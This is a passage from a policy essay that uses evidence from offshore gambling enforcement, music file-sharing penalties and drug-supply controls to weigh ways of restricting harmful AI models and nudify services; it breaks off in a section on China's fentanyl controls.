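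Regulators count different things. Britain's regulator reported 7.8 million illegal gambling URLs (web addresses) in six months and issued 1,005 cease-and-desist notices, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*. Australia's figure for three months was 187 sites. The URL and site counts aren't comparable, because a URL can be a single page and one casino can account for thousands of them.

### Pressure on the casinos' own suppliers

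Offshore casinos usually offer games made by specialist software firms, many of which hold gambling licences in other countries. The Australian regulator, ACMA, chose one operator that ran many illegal sites and wrote to 63 firms whose games appeared on one of those sites. ACMA reports that 27 committed to keeping their games out of Australia and took action, while another seven removed their games or blocked users in Australia from playing them. Gamblers there can then still open the casino's website, but those games don't work.

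The regulator also reported illegal casinos to the firms that host their websites and register their domain names, and most of these firms acted. Closing a site this way stops even VPN users from reaching it, because there is nothing left to connect to. Google removed some blocked services from its Australian search results. All of this comes from the regulator's own account, and the regulator did not measure how much gambling stopped. An operator could still use games from the 29 suppliers that had not acted, or find new suppliers.

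### Blocking the payments

Gamblers have to deposit money before they can play, and most deposit repeatedly. Card networks give each merchant a code for its type of business, so a bank can refuse payments to foreign merchants with the gambling code. The operator may then disguise the payments by using a company with another code or a "mule" account in somebody else's name. An investigator can find these accounts by posing as a customer, making a deposit and noting where the money goes. The regulator passes the details to banks, which refuse further transfers. The operator then has to open another account, or persuade customers to pay through a foreign digital wallet or in cryptocurrency.

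In Australia, many illegal casinos began taking deposits through PayID, which works only between Australian bank accounts, so these supposedly offshore businesses depended on somebody with an account at an Australian bank. The regulator joined the country's financial intelligence agency and several banks in a project to trace such payments.

Parliament went further on August 19, 2026, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australian gambling advertising laws* (2026). From January 1, 2027, banks, digital wallets and other payment firms must take "reasonably practicable" steps to stop money reaching illegal gambling services, as Evans (2026) reports in *Australia introduces new guidance to cut off payments to illegal gambling sites*. The law deliberately sets no method, because what works will differ between banks, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Interactive Gambling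 Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026), which describes the May draft. The draft covered mule accounts and let the regulator give banks the account details it discovers. It blocked deposits but not payments back to customers, which would probably be winnings, so customers could still recover their money from an operator that was leaving.

Norway has had a similar rule since 2010. Its gambling authority considers payment blocking effective and has ordered banks to carry it out, though the need to register citizens' bank account data raised privacy objections. Norway reserves most gambling for state-controlled companies, but around 2020 researchers estimated that offshore sites still had most of the online market for some products. Payment blocking may have kept that share lower, but nobody has measured its effect.

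In the United States, the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbade gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets and required banks and card companies to identify and block such payments under federal rules. PartyGaming, listed on the London stock exchange, got most of its revenue from Americans but stopped taking their money as soon as the act became law. Two private companies, PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed and won many of its customers.

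In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and Full Tilt, alleging that they had disguised deposits as purchases from fake online shops. Both sites then stopped serving Americans, and Full Tilt couldn't repay its players. PokerStars paid to settle the government's claims, took over Full Tilt's assets and returned to the US in 2016 with a licence in New Jersey.

PartyGaming, which had public shareholders, left the American market within days of the payment law, whereas two private companies in the same trade stayed for more than four years, until prosecutors charged their founders. PartyGaming was also under pressure because American police had arrested executives of two other London-listed betting firms that summer.

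### How much gambling stays offshore?

Regulators usually judge their success by channelisation, the share of a market's activity that takes place with licensed suppliers. In terms of money, the calculation is:

channelisation = licensed spending ÷ (licensed spending + offshore spending)

Licensed companies report their revenue to the authorities, so the first figure is fairly reliable. Analysts estimate offshore spending from company accounts, website tracking and industry contacts.

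Estimates based on users can differ greatly from estimates based on spending. Suppose 100 people gamble online and each loses $100 a year on licensed sites, but ten of them also lose $1,000 each offshore. Only 10% of gamblers use offshore sites, but those sites take half the money. The share of users can also be larger than the share of spending if many people try an offshore site once and spend little there.

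Published estimates for Australia range from 5% to more than half.

| Published | Offshore share | What it measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5% (for 2014) | Money, betting only | Industry consultancy |
| 2019 | 52.7% | Regular online gamblers who had used an offshore site in the past month | University researchers |
| 2023 | About 15% | Money | Regulator |
| 2025 | 36% | Money, all online gambling | Industry data firm, for licensed bookmakers |

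O'Brien reports that the official estimate was A$1.6 billion a year. H2 Gambling Capital (2025) put the figure at A$3.9 billion in a report for Responsible Wagering Australia, the lobby group for licensed online bookmakers. The group used the report to argue for looser rules at home. Its head, Kai Cantwell, told SBC News (2025) that people who can't find the products or prices they want "just go offshore". Emails released by the Department of Infrastructure show that when officials asked about the findings, the group had to ask the researcher for the raw data.

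The industry's figure could still be right. Both estimates imply a total market of nearly A$11 billion, but they differ on how much of it is offshore. H2 also estimates that offshore losses have more than doubled since 2019. That would put the 2019 total below A$1.95 billion, not far from the official figure, so growth could explain much of the gap. On either estimate, Australians were still losing well over a billion dollars a year offshore after several years of warnings and blocks.

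Gainsbury, Abarbanel and Blaszczynski (2019), in *Factors Influencing Internet Gamblers’ Use of Offshore Online Gambling Sites*, surveyed 1,001 Australians from a paid online panel who had gambled online in the past four weeks. Of the 528 who had used an offshore site, 83% had played online slot machines, which no Australian company may legally offer. Whether or not they had gambled offshore, respondents cared little about where a site was regulated and chose sites that were easy to use and looked designed for Australians. Ignorance of the law did not explain who went offshore, so warning people that a site is illegal may deter few of them.

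Australians can legally bet on sport and racing, and the offshore share of that market fell from about 60% in 2004 to 5% in 2014, according to industry estimates cited by Gainsbury and colleagues. In France the offshore share fell from 65% to 20% within two years of a new licensing law. Some of this decline came from offshore companies that took out licences and kept their customers. Governments brought those companies under their rules by offering them a legal market, but Australia has no legal market for online casinos.

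### Licences and taxes in Europe

Gambling companies often argue that high taxes also drive customers offshore, because licensed sites then have to offer worse odds. A report for the Swedish gambling industry put the best rate at 15 to 20% of gross gambling revenue, the money left after paying winnings. Marionneau, Matteucci and colleagues (2025), in *Channelling and taxation in European online gambling markets*, tested the argument with data from 29 countries. They found no sign that higher taxes went with lower channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites. For betting in 2018, countries with higher taxes had higher channelisation, up to a rate of roughly 30%. For casino games there was no link. The betting result comes from only 14 countries, and high taxes may not have caused it, since a government with firm control of its market may find it easier to set higher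 taxes.

Denmark raised its gambling tax from 20% to 28% in 2021. An industry-funded report had predicted that channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators, would fall from 84% to 76%. Instead, channelisation held steady for casino games and rose for betting, but the data end in 2021, the first year of the higher tax.

Average channelisation across the 29 countries rose from 42% in 2015 to 65% in 2021 for betting, and from 24% to 55% for casino games. But offshore spending also grew after inflation, by 4% for betting and 37% for casino games, while spending at licensed sites grew by more than 140%. If a market starts evenly split between licensed and offshore sites and each half grows at the casino rates, channelisation rises from 50% to 64% even though people lose 37% more offshore. That would be a poor result for a government that wants less harm, particularly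 since people can also ruin themselves on licensed sites.

Marionneau and colleagues also found no significant link between channelisation and having a law on website or payment blocking. This is weak evidence against blocking, because the data show only whether a country had such a law in 2023, not whether it used it. France's regulator could have payments blocked without going to court, but by 2020 had never done so. Another weakness is that the spending figures came from H2, the firm that later worked for the Australian bookmakers, which doesn't publish its exact method.

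Britain, which licenses online casinos as well as betting, was one of only four countries in the data with neither kind of blocking law. Halvorsen reports new research that put the use of illegal sites there at 1%, which suggests that a broad legal market can keep most customers on licensed sites without a block. But the 1% is a share of users, and a few heavy gamblers could account for a much larger share of the money.

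### Which AI suppliers have something to lose

Regulators have had the most success with gambling firms that wanted something only a government or a respectable partner could provide, such as a licence, a stock-market listing or a bank account. Several kinds of AI supplier are in a similar position.

| AI supplier | Needs users' payments | Has a reputation or lawful business to protect | Likely response to pressure |
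|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling access to its own closed model | Yes | Yes | Comply or geoblock the country |
| Commercial host of open-weight models | Yes | Often | Drop the model or the country |
| Nudify service | Usually | Rarely | Return at new addresses while money still arrives |
| Developer that gives its weights away | No, unless it also sells a service | Varies | Protect the paid service; the weights stay public |
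| Anonymous person who posts a modified model | No | No | None |

The evidence from gambling applies best to companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they depend on subscriptions and on business customers whose lawyers ask about legal risks. It also applies to Chinese companies that sell online access to their models, and to DeepSeek's own chatbot service. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in 2025, as one would expect of a company that hoped to return to the market.

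Nudify services resemble the casino with 20 addresses. They want money but have little reputation to lose, so a warning letter is unlikely to persuade them. Payment blocking is more promising, particularly for teenagers, who may have a bank card but no cryptocurrency. The block would have to be quick, because a customer who wants one picture pays only once, while a gambler pays repeatedly and the bank has many chances to notice.

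The letters to software firms suggest that pressure on suppliers could also work against nudify services. A service may depend on another company's model, cloud computers or payment system, and those suppliers may drop it to protect their own business. This works when the supplier keeps control of what it provides, as the makers of online casino games do, but not when the service runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

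## Do penalties deter users? Evidence from file-sharers, gamblers and drug users

The two sides also disagree on a second point, whether penalties deter users. Supporters of punishing harmful use think the threat of a penalty will stop many would-be offenders. Supporters of access controls doubt it, because a state can catch so few users that the rest can reasonably carry on.

Music file-sharing offers the best evidence. In a peer-to-peer network, people copy files directly from one another's computers, and everybody can see the others' IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Record companies could join, note the addresses and try to find out whose they were. France, Sweden and the United States used this method to threaten individual users.

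### France's three warnings

A 2009 French law created an agency called Hadopi. Copyright holders reported the IP addresses of suspected file-sharers to the agency, which asked the internet provider for the subscriber's name. The subscriber got an email for the first offence and a registered letter for the second. After a third offence within a year, the agency could refer the case to a prosecutor. The law originally let a judge suspend the subscriber's internet connection for up to a month.

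*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared the four largest record companies' weekly iTunes sales in France with their sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009. From then until the data ended in May 2011, they averaged 22 to 25% above the level predicted from sales in the other five countries.

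Sales pulled ahead when the bill reached the National Assembly and French people began searching for its name online. The law took effect only in October 2009, the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010, and nobody had received a penalty by the end of the study, so it was not the experience of being caught that led people to buy music.

Something else in France might have raised sales at the same time. The newspaper Le Monde suggested the iPhone as a cause, but Danaher, Smith and Telang replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in the comparison countries. They also found that sales rose by 30% for rap and hip hop, which French people pirated most, and by only 7% for classical, folk, jazz and Christian music. This would be expected if pirates had started buying music, though the difference between genres was not statistically significant.

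Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, looked at individuals instead. In May 2012 a polling company asked 2,000 French internet users whether they shared files and how likely they thought the agency was to catch an illegal downloader. Their average guess was 36%, though only 3.6% had received a warning themselves.

In a simple comparison, people who put the risk of detection ten percentage points higher were about one point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. The difference is small but statistically clear. However, file-sharing might itself change how people see the risk, since those who have shared files for years without a warning learn that it is low. To address this, the study used a mistaken belief, held by about 12% of respondents, that the agency also monitored files swapped on USB sticks. These people put the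 risk about six points higher. If the mistake affects file-sharing only by making people more afraid of detection, comparing those who made it with those who didn't shows how that fear affects file-sharing.

With this correction, perceived risk had no statistically significant effect on whether people shared files or how often. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect, but their figures don't support that conclusion, because the survey could easily have missed such an effect. The corrected estimate is about five times larger than the simple one, and it is so imprecise that the effect of ten extra points of perceived risk could have been anywhere from an 11-point cut, approximately, in the use of peer-to-peer networks to a one-point rise.

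In *Une évaluation des effets de l'Hadopi via les perceptions et comportements*, Darmon and Pénard reanalysed the same survey, separating music from films. For music, people who saw a higher risk of detection used peer-to-peer networks less, and this time the result was statistically clear. For films, there was no clear effect.

The two French studies conflict less than they seem to. The iTunes study covers music, and the second analysis of the survey also found deterrence for music. The iTunes study also measures the response of the whole country in 2009, while the survey compares French people with one another three years later. If the publicity made nearly everybody a little more careful, sales would rise across France, but comparing more and less worried people might show very little difference. People can also buy a few more songs without giving up piracy. In the survey, people with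 many friends who pirated tended to switch from peer-to-peer networks to download sites that the agency did not monitor.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that sales rose because publicity taught people about lawful services, not because of fear. Danaher and colleagues point out that the agency did not begin its own publicity until mid-2010, more than a year after sales rose. But newspapers and television covered the bill heavily in spring 2009, which could also have taught people about lawful services. Neither study can separate the effect of fear from the effect of learning about these services.

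### One prosecution file for every 13,500 warnings

By September 16, 2015, according to Darmon and Pénard, the agency had sent 5.4 million warnings and 500,000 second warnings, and had passed 400 files to prosecutors, or one for every 13,500 warnings. The agency knew the outcome of 56 of the cases, and just over half of those had led to a conviction, with fines of €50 to €1,000.

Subscribers who failed to stop others misusing their connection faced a maximum fine of €1,500. If all 400 files had led to that fine, the average would have been about 11 cents per warning, when a song on iTunes cost about a euro. Even for those who had received a second warning, the chance of a file reaching a prosecutor was about one in 1,250, so the expected fine was at most €1.20. Becker's formula implies that hardly anybody would stop file-sharing because of an expected fine that small.

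So if the law deterred people, it did so through what they believed about the risk. In the 2012 survey, 58% said they knew how the scheme worked, but only 7.5% described it entirely correctly. Those who understood it well put the risk of detection at 20% on average, and the others put it at 38%. Both figures were far too high as estimates of the risk of punishment, though a warning was much more likely than a fine. Deterrence that depends on people misunderstanding the scheme weakens as they learn how it works, and the people who offend most have the most reason to learn.

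The warning letter may also have worked by itself. Subscribers who get one learn that somebody is watching their connection, and parents may learn what their children are doing. *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), by Arcom, the regulator that took over the scheme in 2022, claims that 75% of subscribers warned at each stage do not offend again. It also reports that the number of people using peer-to-peer networks in France fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025.

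Neither figure shows that people stopped pirating. The scheme detects only peer-to-peer sharing, so a subscriber who switches to an illegal streaming site counts as having stopped. Among French people who pirate, the share using peer-to-peer networks fell from 73% to 18% over those years, while the share using illegal streaming or download sites rose to 80%. Faster connections would have drawn many of them to streaming even without the scheme. Arcom itself says that a quarter of internet users still consume pirated material.

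Identifying users on this scale also raises legal problems. On April 30, 2026, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the scheme breached European Union law (*Protecting copyright from piracy*). Arcom may still send the first two warnings, but a court or an independent body must approve before Arcom links a subscriber's name to pirated works for a third time. This requirement slows the step that leads to punishment.

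### Sweden and the American lawsuits

Sweden's law, in force from April 1, 2009, made it easier for copyright holders to identify file-sharers and sue them. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% over the first six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because hardly anybody enforced the law.

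An earlier version of Adermon and Liang's research, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on cinema ticket or DVD sales. Pirated films seem to have replaced purchases less than pirated music did. *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe* (2012) reports a survey of about a thousand Swedes aged 15 to 25, conducted three months before the law and again six months later. They shared files somewhat less often but felt no more social pressure against it, which suggests why behaviour returned to normal so quickly once the fear passed.

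American record companies had gone much further, suing 261 people on a single day in September 2003. Within five years they had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to *RIAA v. The People* (2008), a report by the EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the campaign. Settlements were often over $5,000, a defence lawyer said in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). People usually paid whether or not they were guilty, because hiring a lawyer cost more. The companies also sued some people who had died and some who had no internet access.

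Before the lawsuits, 29% of American internet users, or about 35 million people, told pollsters that they downloaded music. By the end of 2003 the share was 14%, according to *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads* (Mark, 2004). If 30,000 of those 35 million eventually paid $5,000 each, the average cost was about $4 per downloader over five years. As in France, people reacted far more strongly than the odds of having to pay justified.

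The figures come from telephone surveys, and some people may have become less willing to admit to downloading. But researchers who observed behaviour directly also saw a fall. *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) tracked 2,056 users of Kazaa, then the most popular file-sharing network, for a year. Most of the heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%, and most of the others cut theirs to about a third, according to the passages quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012). After a court made it harder for record companies to learn file-sharers' names in December 2003, the people still on the network began using it more often. That fits the idea that people respond to the chance of being identified. However, some of the sharers who disappeared may have moved to other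 networks.

Even after these cuts, Kazaa users could find most of the music they wanted, because a few sharers can supply everybody. A few people reposting a banned AI model could likewise supply everybody.

Downloading then partly recovered. The share of internet users who downloaded music was back up to 18% by February 2004 and 22% by January 2005, according to Pew Research Center's *One in five downloaders has copied files from other people's iPods* (2005), though this was still well below the 32% of October 2002. By January 2005, almost half of those who downloaded music or videos had got files from outside peer-to-peer networks and paid services, for example by email, from websites or from a friend's music player. *Lesson Spurned* found that the lawsuits reduced only music downloading, because users knew that nobody was suing over films or software, and that even this effect slowly wore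 off.

| Measure | First effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| American lawsuits, from September 2003 | Music downloaders fell from 29% to 14% of internet users | Back to 22% by January 2005 |
| Swedish law, from April 2009 | Internet traffic down 16%, music sales up 36% | Almost no effect after six months |
| French law, from March 2009 | iTunes sales up 22–25% | Sales still above the expected level two years later |

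France's effect may have lasted longer because warnings kept arriving. From September 2010, millions of French households were reminded that they were being monitored, whereas Swedes heard a great deal about their law in spring 2009 and then saw few consequences. The French data end only eight months after the first warnings, which is too early to confirm this explanation. The gap between France and other countries may also have begun to narrow by then, but the figures are too noisy to tell.

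### Countries that punish the gambler

Unlike Australia, Singapore, Japan and Poland punish people who gamble with offshore operators.

In 2015 Singapore made it an offence to gamble with an unlicensed online operator, with a fine of up to S$5,000, six months in prison or both. The maximum fine is now S$10,000. In surveys by the National Council on Problem Gambling, 0.3% of residents admitted to illegal online gambling in 2020 and 1% in 2023. Both figures are very low by international standards, even if some people hid the offence from interviewers. But Singapore introduced website and payment blocking at the same time as the offence, and from 2016 it let two domestic operators take bets online, so any of these measures could explain the low figures. The rise between 2020 and 2023 came while the penalties were getting heavier.

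Japan offers a better test, because it punished players for years without ordering internet providers to block the casinos. Its criminal code has long banned most gambling, with fines of up to ¥500,000 and prison for habitual gamblers. A police study published in 2025 still estimated that 1.97 million people were using online casinos, and about four in ten of those surveyed did not know that this was illegal. Police took action against 279 people over online casinos in 2024, up from 107 the year before. That is about one person for every 7,000 users, so the average gambler's expected fine was at most about ¥70 a year. The ban, which many people did not know about and the police seldom enforced, did not stop large numbers of people in Japan from gambling online.

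Since then the police have pursued comedians and professional athletes in widely reported cases, and in September 2025 Japan banned advertising and promoting online casinos. If a new survey found far fewer players, publicity would be a likely reason. In Australia, ignorance of the law did not explain who gambled offshore, so informing people about the law may have less effect elsewhere than it could in Japan.

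Poland had long made it an offence to take part in foreign online gambling, and in 2017 it added a register of blocked websites and a ban on payments to the operators. Any decline in offshore play after 2017 would therefore be evidence that the blocks or the licensed alternatives worked, not that the offence deterred players. No study from any of the three countries seems to separate the effect of punishing players from the effect of blocking sites.

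### What happened when drug users no longer faced prosecution

Drug laws allow the reverse test, because some governments have removed a penalty. If the penalty had been deterring people, more of them should have started using drugs after its removal.

Portugal stopped treating possession of small amounts of drugs as a crime in July 2001. Police still confiscate the drugs and send the user to a panel that can impose a fine or suggest treatment. In national surveys, the share of adults who had used an illegal drug in the past year was 3.4% in 2001, 3.7% in 2007 and 2.7% in 2012. Criminal penalties had apparently been deterring very few people. But Portugal also expanded treatment in the same period, which may have offset some increase in use.

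Oregon went further and fared much worse. From February 2021, people caught with a small amount of any drug faced a $100 ticket, which they could cancel by calling a health hotline. Overdose deaths rose sharply, and the state made possession a crime again in September 2024.

Researchers disagree about whether decriminalisation in Oregon caused the deaths. Noah Spencer compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier death rates followed a similar trend. He estimated that decriminalisation led to 182 extra deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. A team led by Spruha Joshi studied the first year with a similar method and found no link. In 2024 a third group, led by Michael Zoorob, examined the spread of fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a small error in the dose can kill. Police laboratories in Oregon began finding much more of it in the first half of 2021, just as the new law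 took effect. Once the group allowed for fentanyl's arrival in each state, the link between decriminalisation and deaths disappeared.

Whether to adjust for fentanyl depends on whether the law helped bring it to Oregon. If it did, adjusting hides part of the damage the law caused. If fentanyl would have come anyway, not adjusting attributes the effects of a change in the drug supply to the law. It seems more likely that fentanyl would have come anyway, because it was spreading west across the country in those years and dealing remained a crime in Oregon. But deaths are a poor measure of how many people use drugs. Deaths can rise sharply when fentanyl replaces heroin, even if nobody new starts, so none of the three studies shows whether Oregon's old penalties had been deterring use.

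Oregon had also reduced possession of small amounts of drugs from a felony to a lesser offence in 2017, so the change in 2021 removed a fairly weak threat. Many drug users are addicted, which makes them harder to deter than someone who wants a fake picture of a classmate.

### When penalties on users work

Threats deterred file-sharers when the threats received heavy news coverage, when people overestimated their chance of being caught, and when they could buy the same music legally for about a euro. The effect faded when enforcement did not follow. Some users, especially the most knowledgeable, also moved to places nobody monitored.

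Misuse of AI meets these conditions only in part. Blackmailers and fraudsters lack the lawful substitute that music pirates have. Someone who publishes a fake nude picture is much more likely to be caught than someone who makes one in private. A law against merely using a foreign chatbot would be closer to Japan's gambling law, which has millions of offenders but only a few hundred cases.

The file-sharing evidence suggests that a new offence will deter users most in its first months. To make the effect last, a government would have to follow the announcement with regular, visible cases. Teenagers who would otherwise use a nudify service on impulse seem the most likely to respond, because many may not know that it is a crime. But no study of file-sharing, gambling or drugs covers people who, like these teenagers, have a particular victim in mind.

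An experiment could settle much of this. Arcom could have run one by choosing at random which reported subscribers got a warning letter at once and which got it a few months later. Comparing the two groups, including their use of streaming sites, would show how much the letter reduced piracy and how much it only moved it elsewhere. Police who obtain a nudify service's customer list could do the same with first-time users, as long as they did not delay action against anyone still harming a victim. They could also vary the wording, with one letter stressing the penalty and another the harm to the person in the picture. Police have already tried messages of this kind on people who looked for attacks for hire.

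To isolate the effect of a penalty, researchers need places that change the penalty and nothing else. The school surveys that could test blocks on nudify services would also work here, in neighbouring states that criminalise creating fake nudes in different years and don't block any sites. The surveys would have to run for at least two years, because researchers who studied Sweden's law for only six months would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

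## What pressure on suppliers achieves: evidence from drug markets

Governments that threaten drug users usually put much more effort into stopping sellers. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) estimated that American governments were spending about $40 billion a year on drug control, three-quarters of it on enforcement. Most people in prison for drug offences had helped to distribute drugs. As with AI models, many of the suppliers are abroad. Decades of records on prices, hospital admissions and deaths show what happened when governments put pressure on suppliers.

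### Enforcement as a tax on sellers

A smuggler who loses a shipment has to replace it, and couriers who risk prison want higher pay, just as miners earn more than people who do similar work above ground. Sellers add these costs to the price. Enforcement works like a tax, except that it raises no revenue and the government has to pay for policing.

How far use then falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use for each 1% rise in price:

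change in use (%) = elasticity × change in price (%)

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, put the typical estimate for illegal drugs at about −0.5, though reliable data are scarce. Suppose users buy 1,000 doses a week at $100 each, and police raids push the price up by 10%. Use falls by 5%, to 950 doses, but users now spend $104,500 instead of $100,000. If the elasticity were −2, they would buy 800 doses and spend $88,000. For small price changes the rule is:

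change in spending (%) = (1 + elasticity) × change in price (%)

In a competitive market, sellers as a group earn just enough to cover their costs, including compensation for the risk of prison. Users' total spending therefore roughly equals the value of the resources the trade uses, including vehicles, guards, bribes and time in prison. When the price elasticity of demand is between 0 and −1, tougher enforcement reduces drug use but increases the resources the trade uses.

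Becker and colleagues use this to work out when enforcement is wasteful. At an elasticity of −0.5, preventing one $100 dose takes away something worth $100 to the user and adds about $100 to sellers' total costs. Preventing it is therefore worthwhile only if the dose would do more than $200 of harm to other people. In general, the harm to others has to exceed the price divided by the size of the elasticity, so at an elasticity of −2 the threshold for the same dose is $50. The harm must also cover the cost of police and prisons.

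The calculation counts the user's enjoyment as a benefit, which is doubtful for somebody with an addiction who wants to stop. Its result also depends on how AI is used. Stopping voice-cloning fraud easily passes the test, because the fraudster's gain is the victim's loss. Making a popular open-weight model harder for everybody to get is likely to fail, because most of its users harm nobody.

The same analysis implies that police should concentrate on small, new and financially weak sellers. Driving them out raises the price, while a raid on the most efficient supplier mostly reduces that supplier's profit. Becker and colleagues also argue that a tax on a legal drug could cut use by more than prohibition does, provided the police keep untaxed sellers out. The tax would raise the price users pay without making anyone spend more on smuggling.

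### Tougher enforcement and falling prices

American cocaine prices fell while enforcement appears to have become tougher, contrary to the theory that pressure on suppliers raises prices. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller was more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. Pollack and Reuter (2014) concluded in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* that prohibition itself keeps prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The few studies available all have serious weaknesses, so tougher enforcement could still raise prices slightly.

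Pressure in the producing countries has even less effect on prices, because farmers and local traders receive only 1–2% of the retail price in rich countries. If crop eradication made cocaine five times as expensive in Colombia, the price in Los Angeles would rise by 4–8%. At a price elasticity of −0.5, use would fall by 2–4%.

Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement works better at keeping a new drug from becoming popular than at shrinking an established market. A drug market may settle with either few users and high prices or many users and low prices, and it is much harder to shrink a large market than to keep a small one small. They admit that this is hard to test, because there is so little data on new markets. If the same holds for nudify services, blocking one should do more good before most pupils in a school have heard of it than afterwards.

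### The cost of cutting cocaine use by 1%

In *Controlling Cocaine*, a study for the research institute RAND, Rydell and Everingham (1994) modelled the American cocaine market to compare four programmes for cutting consumption. The table gives the extra spending each programme would need to cut consumption over 15 years by a discounted total of 1% of one year's consumption.

| Programme | Share of the $13 billion spent on all four | Extra spending needed |
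|---|---|---|
| Treatment of heavy users | 7% | $34 million |
| Domestic policing and prisons | 73% | $246 million |
| Interdiction (seizing drugs on their way to the US) | 13% | $366 million |
| Action in producing countries | 7% | $783 million |

In the model, an extra $246 million for domestic policing raises sellers' costs by $750 million a year. That is 2% of the $37.6 billion that users spent on cocaine, so prices rise by 2% and, with a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, use falls by 1%. Treatment doesn't work by raising the price. Most people stop using cocaine while they are in treatment, and some don't return to it. Each heavy user who stopped reduced consumption by about as much as eight light users stopping would have.

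Rydell and Everingham calculated that policing would become the cheaper option only if users responded seven times more strongly to price. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government on security, soon contradicted their findings on smuggling. It estimated that a 1% cut through interdiction near the producing countries would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Supporters of treatment in the Clinton administration cited Rydell and Everingham's RAND figures, and a congressional committee that wanted more interdiction cited the institute's.

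The White House drug policy office asked a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to assess both studies. In 1999 the committee called the RAND model a useful way to think about the cocaine trade but rejected its numbers as a basis for policy. Too many of its assumptions about how people make, sell and use cocaine had no support in data, and plausible changes to them could reverse the ranking. The committee criticized the rival study more harshly. *Enforcement or Treatment?* (Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham, 1996) reported the same ranking in a journal, but it used the RAND model, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

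The fall in cocaine prices is another reason to doubt the model, which assumes that sellers pass their extra costs on to users. If they often don't, policing was even worse value than RAND calculated, though treatment could still have cost more than the model estimated.

### The 1995 methamphetamine shock

Sudden shocks to supply give clearer evidence, because researchers can compare the months before and after. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration closed two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price then tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the paper found no evidence of a large fall in property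 or violent crime.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. If admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over the 18 months, the closures prevented about as many admissions as the country would normally have had in four and a half months. That is a real benefit from action against two firms, but the government would have had to find new targets every year or so to keep it.

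Later, many states restricted sales of cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the different dates of these laws to estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. They found no evidence that people used less of the drug, probably because larger producers, many of them in Mexico, replaced the lost supply. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste.

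### When OxyContin became harder to misuse

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over many hours. People who misused it crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with tablets that are much harder to crush or dissolve, and misuse of OxyContin fell.

Many users moved to heroin, which was cheap but of unknown strength and often injected. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that opioid use stopped rising in the month of the change and that heroin deaths began climbing a month later. The increase was greater in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that one extra person died from heroin for every opioid death the new tablets prevented. By that estimate, d × r in the formula for the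 net cut in harm was about 1, and the change saved no lives overall.

Heroin was spreading across the United States anyway, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2010 would overstate the effect of the new OxyContin tablets. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. States with more misuse then had larger falls in misuse afterwards and larger rises in heroin deaths. This suggests that the new tablets moved people to heroin, unless heroin sellers expanded in those states for some other reason.

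The longer-term results look worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) found that states where OxyContin misuse had been highest later had larger increases in fentanyl deaths and in overdose deaths overall. Powell and Pacula argue that the reformulation brought new customers to illegal sellers, who then expanded and began selling fentanyl. The new tablets may still have protected people who would otherwise have started misusing opioids by crushing OxyContin. Overdose deaths in the next few years would show little of that benefit, because they mostly reflect what happened to people already using opioids.

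A company that tightens the safeguards on its hosted model could likewise push some people to open-weight models without safeguards. It should still refuse to help with fraud, but a fall in abuse on its own service would not show that fraud had fallen overall.

### China's control of fentanyl

Until 2019, China banned fentanyl-type drugs one by one. A chemist could slightly change a banned drug's molecule and sell the result legally until officials banned that version too. On May 1, 2019, after pressure from the United States, China put the whole class under control.

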